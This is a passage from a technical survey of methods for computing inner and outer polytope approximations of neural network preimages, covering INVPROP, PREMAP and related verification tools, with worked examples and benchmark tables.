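Assuming the *wanted* outputs to tighten the neurons' ranges, then computing an inner polytope from those ranges, would be circular, because the ranges hold only for inputs that satisfy the assumption. For example, suppose g(x) = −ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, so g ≥ 0 exactly when x ≤ 0. Assuming g ≥ 0 implies that the neuron's input is never positive, so one could replace the ReLU with 0. The lower bound on g would then be 0 everywhere, and the "inner" set would be the whole interval, including the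 positive inputs, where g is negative. Assuming the unwanted outputs is safe, because the resulting bounds hold for every unwanted input and so can't exclude any of them by mistake.

Zhang and colleagues adapted INVPROP in this way for their parking task. Averaged over the four lots, its inner approximations had an estimated coverage of 0.909 and took 2.4 seconds, while its outer ones had a coverage of 1.059 and took 0.84 seconds. The inner approximations took about three times as long, roughly as expected, because each lot has three output conditions and an inner approximation needs a separate outer one for each. The version of INVPROP in auto_LiRPA, a software library for computing linear bounds, now produces both inner and outer approximations. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on three larger controllers, it was slower than PREMAP.

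As Zhang and colleagues note, the result is the complement of a union of polytopes rather than a union of disjoint polytopes. For example, cutting a small square from the middle of a larger one leaves a frame, which isn't convex. A point lies outside a polytope with m sides if it violates at least one of the m inequalities, so the outside consists of m overlapping regions. Letting region j contain only the points that satisfy the first j − 1 inequalities and violate the j-th makes the regions disjoint. With K output conditions, intersecting K such lists of regions gives up to mᴷ combinations. For 40 half-planes and three conditions that is 64,000, although most would be empty.

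Checking whether a single input is in the complement is still easy, so sampling can estimate its volume. But one can't compute the volume by adding up separate pieces, and a program that needs convex regions, such as one that optimises over the safe inputs, must first convert the complement into such regions.

*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes another way to get an inner set from an outer one. The method finds the smallest and largest values of each coordinate among the states that can reach the target in one step, which gives a box around the preimage. It then looks for the largest subset of the box whose next states, overestimated by a forward bound, all lie in the target. The forward bound proves that this subset is inside the preimage, and the box only narrows the search.

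### Control and outlier detection

Kotha and colleagues' main test was a double integrator, a simple model of an object that a controller pushes, described by its position and velocity. The target was an obstacle to avoid, the set of states with position between 4.5 and 5.0 and velocity between −0.25 and 0.25. An outer approximation suits this purpose because the system can't reach the obstacle from any state outside the approximation.

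To compute preimages several steps back, the researchers joined copies of the network that computes one step of the controlled system. Ten steps made a network of 21 layers. They reused the inner-layer bounds from the shorter networks but kept the original obstacle as the target each time. Using the previous step's outer approximation as the target would have carried its excess volume into every later step. They enclosed each preimage with 40 half-planes at evenly spaced angles.

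Kotha and colleagues compared INVPROP with ReBreach-LP, the best earlier method available, which Albool and Shoukry describe as keeping one box per time step. In a second test, the network sorted points in a plane into two classes and had a third output for points unlike its training data. The preimage was the set of inputs that the network classified as similar to its training data. For this test, Kotha and colleagues compared INVPROP with the mixed-integer program.

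| Test | Method | Input splitting | Outer volume ÷ preimage volume | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | ReBreach-LP | yes | 4,021 | 42.9 s |
| Double integrator | INVPROP | no | 1.46 | 17.9 s |
| Outlier detector | Mixed-integer program | no | 1.47 | 1,562 s |
| Outlier detector | INVPROP | no | 4.39 | 3.8 s |
| Outlier detector | INVPROP | four quadrants | 1.14 | 12.0 s |

The outlier results separate two sources of excess volume. The mixed-integer program has no relaxation error, so its ratio of 1.47 comes almost entirely from enclosing a nonconvex preimage in one convex set. INVPROP's relaxation raises the ratio to 4.39. Splitting the input space into quadrants reduces both kinds of error, since the relaxation is tighter on smaller regions and a union of four polytopes can fit the preimage more closely than a single one. With the split, INVPROP had less excess volume than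 the mixed-integer program had without it, and took less than a hundredth of the time.

The containment is proved in every case, but the ratios are estimates from a million random points. For the double integrator, if the points were spread over a region containing the whole ReBreach-LP set, which is over 4,000 times larger than the preimage, at most about 250 of them would have landed in the preimage. A count of 250 has a typical error of about 6%, and the ratio of 1.46 would have a typical error of about 0.05. That is far too small to affect the comparison with 4,021, but it would matter when comparing two good methods.

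A third test used a quadrotor model with six state variables, three of them for position. Kotha and colleagues bounded only the three position coordinates, which takes six half-spaces, and reported the volume of the resulting box instead of a ratio to the true preimage. The results therefore show which method is tighter but not how close either comes to the preimage. ReBreach-LP gave a volume of 64 without partitions and 0.064 with 15,625 partitions, which took 662 seconds. INVPROP took 214 seconds without splitting, and the results table lists its volume as 0.0000249. That is about 2,570 times smaller than the better ReBreach-LP result, but the researchers describe it as 257 times smaller, so one of the two figures appears to be off by a factor of ten.

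### Proving that no unwanted inputs exist

Ordinary robustness verification is the special case where the goal is to show that the preimage of the unwanted outputs is empty. If assuming an unwanted output and tightening the bounds leads to a contradiction, then no input in the box produces an unwanted output, and the inner approximation is the entire box.

Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to alpha-beta-CROWN and tested it on 50 handwritten digits for each of four networks. INVPROP raised the number of proofs from 149 to 154 out of 200. An earlier tool, DeepSRGR, which used output constraints with a linear programming solver, proved 133. Its average times on the four networks ranged from 781 to 8,960 seconds, compared with 1 to 9 seconds with INVPROP. The hardware differed, but a gap of two orders of magnitude or more supports the decision to avoid the solver.

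They also tested INVPROP on an object-detection network with 167,000 neurons. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 348 of the 464 test cases almost immediately. With a limit of five minutes per case, it proved 48 of the remaining 116 without INVPROP and 54 with it. For this network, the researchers applied the output constraint only to the last two hidden layers, since tightening every layer would have taken too long.

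### Limits and cheaper ways to tighten

Kotha and colleagues name the quadratic growth in computation as one limit and suggest the same remedy, using output constraints only near the output. The number of directions is another limit. Forty half-planes describe a shape in two dimensions well, but in d dimensions even a box needs 2d half-spaces, and a rounded shape needs far more. The researchers expect INVPROP to work best with boxes when there are many inputs, and leave the choice of other directions to the user. They warn that their input splitting may not scale to many dimensions, since cutting every coordinate once gives four regions for two inputs and more than a million for twenty.

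Zhou and colleagues, who include one of INVPROP's authors, later found a way to use the output condition that needs less computation. Their program takes a linear lower bound on the output, a·x + b, which a verifier has already computed. Unwanted inputs can exist only where this bound is at most 0, so the program shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains all such points. A short formula gives the new limit for each coordinate. On the left half of the example square, the bound −(1 + 2x₁)/3 moves the left edge from −1 to −1/2, as INVPROP's first round does.

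The program then recomputes the neurons' ranges on the smaller box from stored linear bounds. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this can take 0.3 seconds per subregion, compared with 10 seconds for computing the bounds from scratch. On three competition benchmarks, shrinking the box reduced the number of subregions by 35% to 56% and saved time on all three. A more thorough version, which also optimises the limits of individual neurons, removed 52% to 96% of the subregions but took 80% longer on one benchmark. Zhou and colleagues use the method to answer yes-or-no questions, so they discard the parts they cut away. Those parts contain only inputs that satisfy the property, so a program that kept them would be building an inner approximation.

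Albool and Shoukry use the target condition to tighten bounds in networks with polynomial activations instead of ReLUs. Their program finds which values in the last hidden layer could still lead to the target, then carries these narrower ranges back towards the input by inverting each activation that is known to be monotonic. It alternates these steps with ordinary forward bounds and produces both an inner and an outer approximation in the same run. To avoid the circular argument, it includes the neurons' ranges in the definition of each set, so an input belongs to the inner set only if the neuron values it produces stay within those ranges. The resulting sets are sound, but they are generally not convex and therefore not polytopes.

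## Inner polytopes and splitting guided by volume (2023–2024)

INVPROP encloses the unwanted inputs in a union of polytopes and uses the rest of the box as its inner approximation. In *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023) build the inner set directly from disjoint polytopes. They posted the paper in May 2023 and presented it in 2024 at TACAS, a conference on verification tools. Their program, the first version of PREMAP, computes one polytope for the whole box. It then repeatedly splits the part of the box where the largest volume of wanted inputs is still uncovered and computes a new polytope on each side.

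### One polytope from linear lower bounds

Suppose the outputs must satisfy K inequalities. The program builds each one into the network as a final linear layer, so an input is wanted when g₁(x) to g_K(x) are all at least 0. Backward substitution then gives a linear lower bound aᵢ·x + bᵢ for each gᵢ that holds throughout the box C. The polytope consists of the points where all these bounds are at least 0:

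T = {x in C : aᵢ·x + bᵢ ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, K}.

T lies inside the preimage. If x is in T, then x is in C, so gᵢ(x) ≥ aᵢ·x + bᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and f(x) therefore satisfies all K output inequalities.

This argument doesn't require the bounds to be tight. Loose bounds make T smaller, possibly empty, but they can't add an input with the wrong output. If the program uses upper bounds instead of lower ones, the same construction gives an outer approximation.

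In the example network, the chord for both neurons is h/2 + 1, so

g ≥ 1 − (h₁/2 + 1) − (h₂/2 + 1) = −1 − x₁.

This bound is at least 0 only on the left edge of the square, where x₁ = −1. The first polytope therefore has area 0, although the preimage fills 68.75% of the square.

The parking network gives a better start. For the first lot, a square with sides of length 1, the program found these lower bounds on the first lot's lead over each of the other three:

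−3.79x₁ + x₂ + 2.65

0.34x₁ − x₂ + 0.60

−1.11x₁ − x₂ + 1.99

The 0.60 has a minus sign in the 2023 paper, but with that sign no point in the lot would qualify. The plot of the same example in the 2025 PREMAP paper by Zhang and colleagues has a plus sign. With the plus sign, the polytope fills about 60% of the lot.

### Tuning the slopes for volume

The lower line αh for each unstable neuron can have any slope α from 0 to 1, and the program can choose the slopes separately for each output inequality. Ordinary verifiers also tune α, but they do so to raise the linear bound's minimum over the box, which can be the wrong choice for a preimage. For example, a network with one input x between −1 and 1 might compute g(x) = ReLU(x) − 1/4. The wanted inputs are those with x ≥ 1/4, and the linear lower bound is αx − 1/4.

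| α | Lowest value of the bound | Polytope | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1/4 | empty | 0% |
| 1/2 | −3/4 | x ≥ 1/2 | 67% |
| 1 | −5/4 | x ≥ 1/4 | 100% |

A verifier would use α = 0, which gives the true minimum of g but an empty polytope. The slope that gives the loosest bound on that minimum recovers the entire preimage.

Zhang and colleagues therefore tune α to make the polytope T larger. They estimate its volume from the share of N random points that fall in T. A point is in T exactly when the smallest of its K lower bounds is at least 0. Gradient ascent can't improve this count directly, because a tiny change in α usually moves no sample point across the polytope's edge, so the gradient is zero.

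Two substitutions make the count smooth. In place of a score of 1 for points inside and 0 for points outside, the program uses the sigmoid σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which climbs gradually from 0 to 1. In place of the minimum of the bounds ℓ₁ to ℓ_K at a point, it uses a log-sum-exp formula,

−log(e^(−ℓ₁) + … + e^(−ℓ_K)),

which is never above the true minimum and at most log K below it. Unlike the minimum, this formula responds to all K bounds at once. Putting it into the sigmoid gives each point the score

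1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ₁) + … + e^(−ℓ_K)).

The program averages this score over the sample and adjusts the slopes to raise it, keeping each α between 0 and 1.

The average is a poor estimate of volume. With the parking bounds above, the point (0.5, 0.5) lies inside the polytope and scores 0.41, while (0.9, 0.1) lies outside and scores 0.26. In the one-neuron network, the average over all inputs rises only from 0.438 at α = 0 to 0.442 at α = 1, while the polytope grows from empty to the whole preimage. But gradient ascent needs only the direction of improvement, which is correct here. Judging by the lines plotted in the 2025 paper, tuning enlarged the polytope from about 60% to about 65% of the first parking lot.

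Tuning can't help in the two-neuron example, where the lower bound on g uses only chords. The program has to split the square.

### Choosing a subregion and a cut

After each cut, every subregion has its own polytope, computed with bounds that only need to hold there. The next subregion to split is the one with the highest priority, defined as

estimated volume of the preimage in the subregion − estimated volume of its polytope.

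The program estimates both volumes by sampling the subregion. A subregion has no gap if its polytope covers all the wanted inputs in it, or if it contains no wanted inputs. In either case, the program works on other subregions instead of splitting it.

For input splitting, the program tries halving the subregion along each coordinate, computes the two resulting polytopes for each cut, and keeps the cut with the largest total estimated volume. With d inputs, each split requires 2d polytopes, which the program computes in parallel. A common rule that needs less computation is to cut the longest side without trying the others. Raw volume can't rank the cuts when all the trial polytopes are empty, so the 2025 version uses a smoothed score here too.

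Input splitting becomes less effective as the number of inputs grows. The width of a first-layer neuron's range is the sum of the contributions from its inputs. If two inputs contribute equally, halving the interval of one narrows the range by 25%, but with 784 equal contributions, one for each pixel of a small image, it narrows the range by only 0.06%.

Neuron splitting avoids this problem by dividing a subregion according to the sign of one unstable neuron's input h. The ReLU outputs h where h is positive and 0 elsewhere, so neither part needs a relaxation for that neuron. To choose the neuron, the program runs the sample points through the network once and counts, for each unstable neuron, how many points make h positive. It then picks the neuron that divides the points most evenly.

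This rule needs no trial polytopes, but it ignores how much the neuron affects the output. A neuron with a tiny outgoing weight may divide the points perfectly, but splitting it would gain almost nothing. Later programs score neurons in other ways. In deeper layers, the boundary where h = 0 usually bends, so the program cuts along a linear bound on h instead to keep the pieces polytopes.

The loop ends when the estimated total volume of the polytopes reaches a chosen share of the estimated preimage volume, or after a fixed number of iterations. The subregions don't overlap, and each always has a polytope inside the preimage, so every iteration produces a valid union of disjoint polytopes. A user can therefore stop the loop early and keep the result, which makes this an anytime algorithm. More iterations usually increase the total volume, but this isn't guaranteed because the method tunes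 α by sampling.

### The example, cut by cut

Input splitting at x₁ = 0 cuts the example square into two halves. The left half has the bound −(1 + 2x₁)/3, as before, so its polytope is the strip with x₁ ≤ −1/2, which has area 1. The right half has the bound −(1 + 4x₁)/3, which is negative throughout, so its polytope is empty.

Cutting at x₂ = 0 also gives a total area of 1. In the top half, h₁ ranges from −1 to 2 and h₂ from −2 to 1, and the lower bound is −(1 + 3x₁ + x₂)/3. The polytope is the region where 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1, which has area 1/2, and the bottom half contains its mirror image. Both cuts give the same area, so suppose the program picks x₁.

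The left half now contains a wanted area of 2 and a polytope of area 1, so its gap is 1. The right half has a wanted area of 0.75 and no polytope, so its gap is 0.75. The left half has the larger gap, so the program splits it next. Cutting it at x₁ = −1/2 would give polytopes with a total area of 1.5, while cutting it at x₂ = 0 gives a total of 2, so the program chooses x₂. This cut covers the left half completely because, in the upper quarter, h₂ is never positive and h₁ is at most 1, which makes the linear bound at least 0 everywhere. The same holds in the lower quarter with the neurons exchanged.

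Only the right half still has a gap. Cutting it at x₁ = 1/2 would leave both parts with empty polytopes, while cutting it at x₂ = 0 gives two triangles of area 1/6 each, which brings the total area to 2 + 1/3.

In neuron splitting, h₁ and h₂ also tie, because each neuron divides the square into equal halves. Suppose the program splits on h₁. Where h₁ is negative, its ReLU outputs 0 and the lower bound is −h₂/2, so the polytope is the left triangle, with area 1. Where h₁ is positive, the lower bound is −h₁ − h₂/2, and the polytope is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1/3, 1) and (−1, 1), which has area 1/3. The total area is 4/3, or 48.5% of the preimage.

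The gaps are now 0.75 on the negative side and 0.67 on the positive side. The program splits the negative side on h₂, then the positive side. After that, no subregion has an unstable neuron, and the four polytopes are the exact pieces of the hexagon.

| Number of cuts | Area with input splitting | Coverage | Area with neuron splitting | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 36.4% | 1.33 | 48.5% |
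| 2 | 2 | 72.7% | 2.08 | 75.8% |
| 3 | 2.33 | 84.8% | 2.75 | 100% |

Neuron splitting does better in this example because its cuts run along the diagonals, where the network switches from one linear formula to another. Input cuts run parallel to the axes, so however small the boxes become, the one just inside the hexagon's corner at (1/2, 1/2) still has an unstable neuron, and its polytope misses a sliver.

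### Searching by volume and searching for the worst point

The loop resembles branch and bound, which verifiers such as alpha-beta-CROWN use for yes-or-no questions. A branch-and-bound verifier also splits the box and computes linear bounds on each part. It discards the parts where the lower bound on g is positive and splits the others further. It stops when no parts are left or when it finds a counterexample.

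In the example, after the cut at x₁ = 0, the linear bound falls as low as −1/3 in the left half and −5/3 in the right half. A rule that picks the subregion with the lowest bound would split the right half, where the best available cut adds an area of 1/3. The volume rule instead splits the left half, which adds an area of 1. A verifier would already have stopped, because the point (1, 0) is a counterexample.

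The same difference affects the choice of which neuron to split. Zhang and colleagues explain in the PREMAP paper that verifiers prefer neurons whose splitting most improves the bound at the worst point, which may barely improve it elsewhere in the subregion. For a preimage, raising the bound from −5 to −1 at one corner does not help by itself, because the corner stays outside the polytope. Raising it from slightly below 0 to slightly above 0 over a large area adds that area to the polytope.

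### Tests on control networks

Zhang and colleagues first tested input splitting on the parking and aircraft collision avoidance networks, with a target coverage of 90%. On the four parking lots, the program needed three or four polytopes and an average of 0.72 seconds to reach an estimated coverage of 91.3% to 96.0%. On the nine collision avoidance networks, it needed 6 to 18 polytopes and 4.5 to 18 seconds to reach 90.0% to 92.8%.

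They report that their program was 564 times faster than exact enumeration on the collision avoidance networks, but that figure is inflated because the exact program was inefficient. The number of polytopes is a fairer comparison. Their program covered about 91% of the preimage with an average of 12 polytopes, while exact enumeration used 131.

The next tests used three larger controllers from the 2022 verification competition. One balances a pole on a cart, with four inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Another lands a spacecraft on the moon, with eight inputs and hidden layers of the same size. The third steers an aircraft back into formation with its leader, with eight inputs and two hidden layers of 256 neurons. For each controller, the researchers chose one action or combination of actions, set a target coverage of 75%, and widened the range of one input in steps.

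| Controller | Input varied | Range | Polytopes | Estimated coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | angular velocity | −2 to −1 | 8 | 82.0% | 8.9 s |
| Pole | angular velocity | −2 to −0.5 | 17 | 75.5% | 14.5 s |
| Pole | angular velocity | −2 to 0 | 32 | 76.5% | 27.3 s |
| Lander | vertical velocity | −0.5 to 0 | 38 | 75.5% | 34.3 s |
| Lander | vertical velocity | −1 to 0 | 71 | 75.1% | 63.3 s |
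| Lander | vertical velocity | −2 to 0 | 159 | 75.0% | 134.9 s |
| Formation | vertical position | −0.1 to 0.1 | 26 | 75.8% | 34.6 s |
| Formation | vertical position | −0.2 to 0.2 | 61 | 75.4% | 78.4 s |
| Formation | vertical position | −0.3 to 0.3 | 1,002 | 57.6% | 1,267.3 s |

Most of the coverage figures are just above 75% because the program stops once it reaches that target, so they don't show how much coverage it could have achieved. In the last row, however, the program produced about a thousand polytopes without reaching 75%.

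For the lander, doubling the range roughly doubled both the number of polytopes and the time. The formation controller scaled similarly at first, but then widening the range by half increased the number of polytopes 16-fold. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger network and the number of output conditions. The controller sets rudder and throttle separately, so the desired outputs must satisfy six inequalities, and a point counts as covered only if all six lower bounds are at least 0 there.

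The researchers also trained collision avoidance networks of different sizes. Wider layers required more polytopes, but extra layers caused more difficulty because relaxation errors accumulate. With six hidden layers, estimated coverage was only 62.4% after 5,000 iterations.

All these coverage figures are estimates. The researchers chose samples of 10,000 points after finding that smaller samples led to worse splitting decisions and larger ones slowed each iteration for little gain. If half of such a sample lands in the preimage, an estimated coverage of 90% has a typical error of about 0.4 percentage points. An error of that size hardly matters when comparing 57.6% with 75%, but if the reported coverage is 90.0%, the true coverage could easily be slightly below the target.

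### Which choices made the difference

To test the priority rule, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a random choice of subregion. In a separate test, they kept the priority rule but cut the longest side instead of trying every coordinate. The table gives the number of polytopes and the time for each version.

| Task | Random subregion | Longest side | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 41 (8.7 s) | 4 (1.0 s) | 4 (0.7 s) |
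| Collision avoidance | 56 (29.2 s) | 72 (30.8 s) | 13 (13.6 s) |
| Pole | 151 (84.6 s) | 34 (12.3 s) | 32 (17.2 s) |
| Lander | 481 (505.7 s) | 238 (119.7 s) | 130 (154.9 s) |
| Formation | 502 (587.9 s) | 105 (65.9 s) | 83 (112.0 s) |

The priority rule is clearly worth using. With random choices, the program was slower on every task and reached only 61.8% coverage on the formation controller. The case for trying every coordinate is weaker because, although it never produced more polytopes than the longest-side rule, it took longer on all three larger controllers. Trying every coordinate is better for a user who wants a short list of polytopes, but the longest-side rule may be better for one who only wants to reach a given coverage quickly.

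Tuning the slopes α had the largest effect. With a target of 75% coverage and a limit of 5,000 iterations, the program reached the target in all four tests when it tuned α, using 32 to 154 polytopes. Without tuning, it reached the target only for the pole controller's second action, where it used 40 polytopes instead of 32 but finished about four seconds sooner. The other three untuned runs each produced 5,002 polytopes, took 19 to 84 minutes, and covered 51.4% to 63.5%.

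The researchers also compared the two kinds of splitting on small input regions.

| Task | Polytopes, input splitting | Time | Polytopes, neuron splitting | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13 | 10.1 s | 57 | 12.3 s |
| Pole | 3 | 4.2 s | 106 | 12.6 s |
| Lander | 36 | 35.1 s | 134 | 14.2 s |
| Formation | 2 | 3.6 s | 226 | 34.9 s |

Input splitting needed far fewer polytopes than neuron splitting on all four tasks, the reverse of the result in the two-neuron example. These networks have many unstable neurons even on a small region, and halving an important input can fix several of them at once, while each neuron split fixes only one. Neuron splitting was still faster on the lander because input splitting has to compute 16 trial polytopes for every cut.

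### Handwritten digits

For images, Zhang and colleagues switched to neuron splitting because input splitting had done worse in preliminary tests. They used a six-layer classifier of handwritten digits with 784 input pixels and 100 neurons in each hidden layer. The input box contained altered versions of an image, and the preimage was the part of the box that the network classified correctly. In one set of tests, every pixel could change by a small amount. In the other, the pixels in a square patch could take any value and the rest stayed fixed.

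| Alteration | Polytopes | Estimated coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels, up to 0.05 | 2 | 100.0% | 3.1 s |
| All pixels, up to 0.07 | 247 | 75.2% | 121.7 s |
| All pixels, up to 0.08 | 522 | 75.1% | 305.9 s |
| All pixels, up to 0.09 | 733 | 16.5% | 507.1 s |
| 3 × 3 patch, centre | 1 | 100.0% | 2.6 s |
| 4 × 4 patch, centre | 678 | 38.2% | 456.0 s |
| 6 × 6 patch, corner | 2 | 100.0% | 9.1 s |
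| 7 × 7 patch, corner | 7 | 84.2% | 10.1 s |

Patches in the centre were much harder than patches in the corner. The researchers suggest that central pixels influence the output more and so make more neurons unstable, which fits with digits rarely reaching the corners.

Zhang and colleagues stress how much the box grows as the permitted change increases. Raising the permitted change from 0.05 to 0.07 would widen all 784 ranges by a factor of 1.4, so the volume would grow by a factor of 1.4⁷⁸⁴, or more than 10¹¹⁴. However, the difficulty depends on how many neurons become unstable, since the program doesn't have to search that volume point by point.

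High coverage is also a weaker result for images than it appears, because random noise mostly cancels out. Suppose a class's lead over another class is a linear function of 784 pixels, with weights of equal size, and let one unit be the most that a single pixel can shift the lead. The worst noise moves every pixel in the harmful direction and shifts the lead by 784 units. Uniform random noise with the same limit per pixel typically shifts it by about 16 units. Nearly all points in the box can therefore be safe even when the worst one is far from safe.

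The same effect probably explains the sudden drop from 75.1% to 16.5%. In so many dimensions, a linear bound takes similar values at almost all random points, so a small increase in the permitted change can push it below 0 at most of those points.

### Comparison with a verifier

Zhang and colleagues ran alpha-beta-CROWN on four of the competition's yes-or-no problems and compared the answers with their own results.

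| Problem | Verifier's answer | Time | Polytopes | Estimated coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, small region | yes | 3.3 s | 1 | 100.0% | 1.1 s |
| Pole, larger region | no | 6.9 s | 2 | 94.9% | 3.6 s |
| Digit, change up to 0.026 | yes | 3.4 s | 1 | 100.0% | 2.6 s |
| Digit, change up to 0.04 | unknown | 267.1 s | 2 | 100.0% | 3.0 s |

In the second row, the verifier reported only that the property fails somewhere, while the two polytopes identify a set of inputs for which it is guaranteed to hold. The 2023 paper says the result shows that at least 95% of the region satisfies the property. However, its coverage ratio divides by the volume of the preimage, not of the region, so the proved share of the region is smaller.

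The 100% in the last row doesn't settle whether the property holds, which the verifier couldn't determine. It means that every sampled point fell in one of the two polytopes. With 10,000 points, that would show with 95% confidence that the polytopes miss less than about 0.03% of the volume. A counterexample could still exist in the remainder, and in 784 dimensions the volume around it could be far too small for any sample to reach. If the linear bounds had been at least 0 everywhere in both subregions, they would have proved the property. Alpha-beta-CROWN uses the same kind of bounds and splits, so its failure suggests that the bounds fell below 0 somewhere.

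### Proving a share of the box

An estimated volume isn't enough to verify a property of the form "at least a share p of the inputs are safe", so Zhang and colleagues use the estimate only to decide when to calculate the exact volume. They run the loop until the estimated volume of the polytopes reaches p times the volume of the box, then calculate the exact volume. The property holds if the exact volume also reaches that threshold; otherwise, the loop continues.

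The first test checked whether the network chooses the first parking lot on at least 95% of that lot's area. The program took 0.94 seconds to find two polytopes whose exact volume was 95.2% of the lot. The second test checked whether a collision avoidance network gives the correct advice, "clear of conflict", for at least 90% of the inputs in a given situation. The program found six polytopes in 5.6 seconds and used them to prove a share of 90.8%.

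These two results also give proved lower bounds on coverage. The preimage can't be larger than the box, so polytopes that fill 95.2% of the box cover at least 95.2% of the preimage, and this holds without an estimate of the preimage's volume. The bound is useful only when the network behaves as wanted on most of the box. If the preimage filled half the box, the bound would be only 50% even for a perfect inner approximation. The method also depends on exact volume calculations, and their computing time grows quickly with the number of inputs. The parking test had two free inputs and the collision avoidance test had three.

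## PREMAP in 2025: smoother split scores, Lagrange multipliers and test results

The journal version of PREMAP appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in July 2025. Zhang and colleagues kept the 2023 loop, which repeatedly splits the subregion with the most uncovered volume. They changed how the program ranks input cuts and how it uses neuron splits, and they made the same loop produce outer approximations.

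### Ranking cuts when every polytope is empty

The 2023 version ranked input cuts by the total volume of the polytopes they produced. Early in a run, that total is often zero for every cut, because the linear bounds are still too loose to prove that any input lies in the preimage. The ranking then gives no basis for choosing which coordinate to cut.

The 2025 version gives some credit to sample points just outside the polytope. For each sample point, it takes the smallest of the K linear lower bounds and applies the sigmoid σ. A point just outside the polytope scores almost 1/2, and a point far outside scores close to 0. The score of a cut is the average over the sample points, multiplied by the volume of the subregion. The program uses nearly the same formula to tune the slopes α, but the cut score keeps the exact minimum because ranking cuts doesn't require a gradient.

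For example, a network with two inputs between 0 and 8 might compute

g = 1/2 − ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(1 − x₁),

which equals 1/2 − |x₁ − 1|. The wanted inputs are those with x₁ between 1/2 and 3/2, and x₂ has no effect. On the whole box, the two chords give g ≥ −1/2 − 3x₁/4, which is negative everywhere. Cutting along x₂ doesn't change this bound. Cutting at x₁ = 4 raises it to −1/2 − x₁/2 on the left and to the exact value, 3/2 − x₁, on the right. Both are still negative, so the polytopes are empty whichever cut the program makes. The smoothed score nevertheless favours x₁, as it does for the next cut.

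| Range of x₁ before the cut | Share covered, cutting x₁ | Share covered, cutting x₂ | Average score, cutting x₁ | Average score, cutting x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.108 | 0.079 |
| 0 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.288 | 0.198 |
| 0 to 2 | 50% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.378 |

The third cut, at x₁ = 1, makes both bounds exact and covers every wanted input. A program that ranked cuts by raw volume would have to choose the first two arbitrarily, and each cut on x₂ would add a subregion without improving any bound.

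The smoothed score can also be misleading, because it rises when a bound improves at points already inside the polytope, which adds no volume. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the two scores on the Cartpole, Lunarlander and Dubinsrejoin controllers from the earlier tests. For inner approximations, the smoothed score reduced the number of polytopes by an average of 43.6% and the time by 51.0%. Lunarlander accounted for most of this, with reductions of 80.8% and 81.2%. If the averages weight the three controllers equally, the other two averaged about 25% fewer polytopes and 36% less time. For outer approximations, the average reductions were 50.8% and 49.6%.

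### Multipliers that enforce a neuron split

A neuron split removes that neuron's relaxation error and also rules out part of the box, which should tighten the bounds on other neurons. The 2023 version did not use the second effect. One remedy is to recompute every neuron's range with linear programs that include the split as a constraint, but this takes two programs per neuron, or 1,200 after every split for a digit classifier with 600 neurons.

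Zhang and colleagues instead adapted the multipliers from *Beta-CROWN*. Suppose the program has split neuron j and is working on the side where its input h_j is at most 0. Backward substitution from the output has reached this neuron's layer and produced

g ≥ A·h + b,

where h lists the inputs to all the neurons in the layer. For any β ≥ 0, the product βh_j is at most 0 on this side, so adding it keeps the bound valid:

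g ≥ A·h + b + βh_j.

On the other side, where h_j ≥ 0, the program subtracts βh_j. It then continues the substitution back to the inputs and gets a linear bound whose coefficients depend on both α and β. Setting β = 0 gives the 2023 bound. The program tunes β together with α, using the same smoothed volume. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the program can safely stop tuning early.

It may seem odd that adding a term that is never positive could improve a lower bound. If neuron j is in the first layer, it can't. The input to such a neuron is exactly w·x + c, with no ReLU before it, so the final bound is

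a·x + b₀ + β(w·x + c),

where a·x + b₀ is the bound for β = 0. At every point on this side of the split, w·x + c is at most 0, so a positive β can only lower the bound or leave it unchanged. The same is true on the other side, where the program subtracts β(w·x + c) and w·x + c is at least 0. This holds for any choice of slopes α. The polytope for a positive β therefore lies inside the one for β = 0.

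A verifier can still benefit from a first-layer multiplier because it uses only the minimum of the bound, and *Beta-CROWN* takes that minimum over the whole box, including the half that the split excludes. In the earlier example, ReLU(x) − 1/4 with x between −1 and 1, the output on the side where x ≥ 0 is x − 1/4, whose minimum over the whole interval is −5/4. With β = 1, the bound becomes x − 1/4 − x = −1/4, which is the true minimum on that side. But β = 1 is the worst choice for a preimage because it gives an empty polytope, whereas β = 0 recovers every wanted input, x ≥ 1/4.

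In deeper layers, h_j depends on earlier ReLUs, which the program has to relax. The relaxation error from an earlier ReLU is proportional to the size of its coefficient in the bound. Adding βh_j changes these coefficients and can shrink or cancel some of them. The bound improves at points where this reduces the relaxation error by more than β|h_j|, the amount by which the extra term loosens the bound.

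A small network shows the effect. Let x be between −1 and 1 and y between 0 and 1/2, and let u = ReLU(x). A second-layer neuron has the input h = u − y, and the output is

g = 1/2 − u − ReLU(h).

On the side where h ≤ 0, the last term is zero, so g = 1/2 − u. Here u is at most y, and y is at most 1/2, so every input on this side is wanted. Without a multiplier, the program replaces u with its chord, (x + 1)/2, and gets g ≥ −x/2. This covers only the points with x ≤ 0, which make up 80% of the side's area. With a multiplier, the bound before relaxation is

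1/2 − u + β(u − y).

At β = 1, the two u terms cancel and the bound is 1/2 − y, which is at least 0 everywhere, so the polytope now covers the whole side. At (0.4, 0.45), close to the split, the bound has risen from −0.2 to 0.05. At (−1, 0.5), far from the split, it has fallen from 0.5 to 0, but that point remains covered.

Recomputing the range of x would also solve this example, since x can't exceed 1/2 where h ≤ 0, and the chord on the shorter range is low enough. *Beta-CROWN* includes separate multipliers for tightening neurons' ranges. A first-layer split can help tighten them, because each end of a range is a minimum or maximum over the box. But according to Björklund and colleagues, programs that use these multipliers typically update only the final layer's bound, because optimising the rest takes too much computation.

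### Digit tests with and without multipliers

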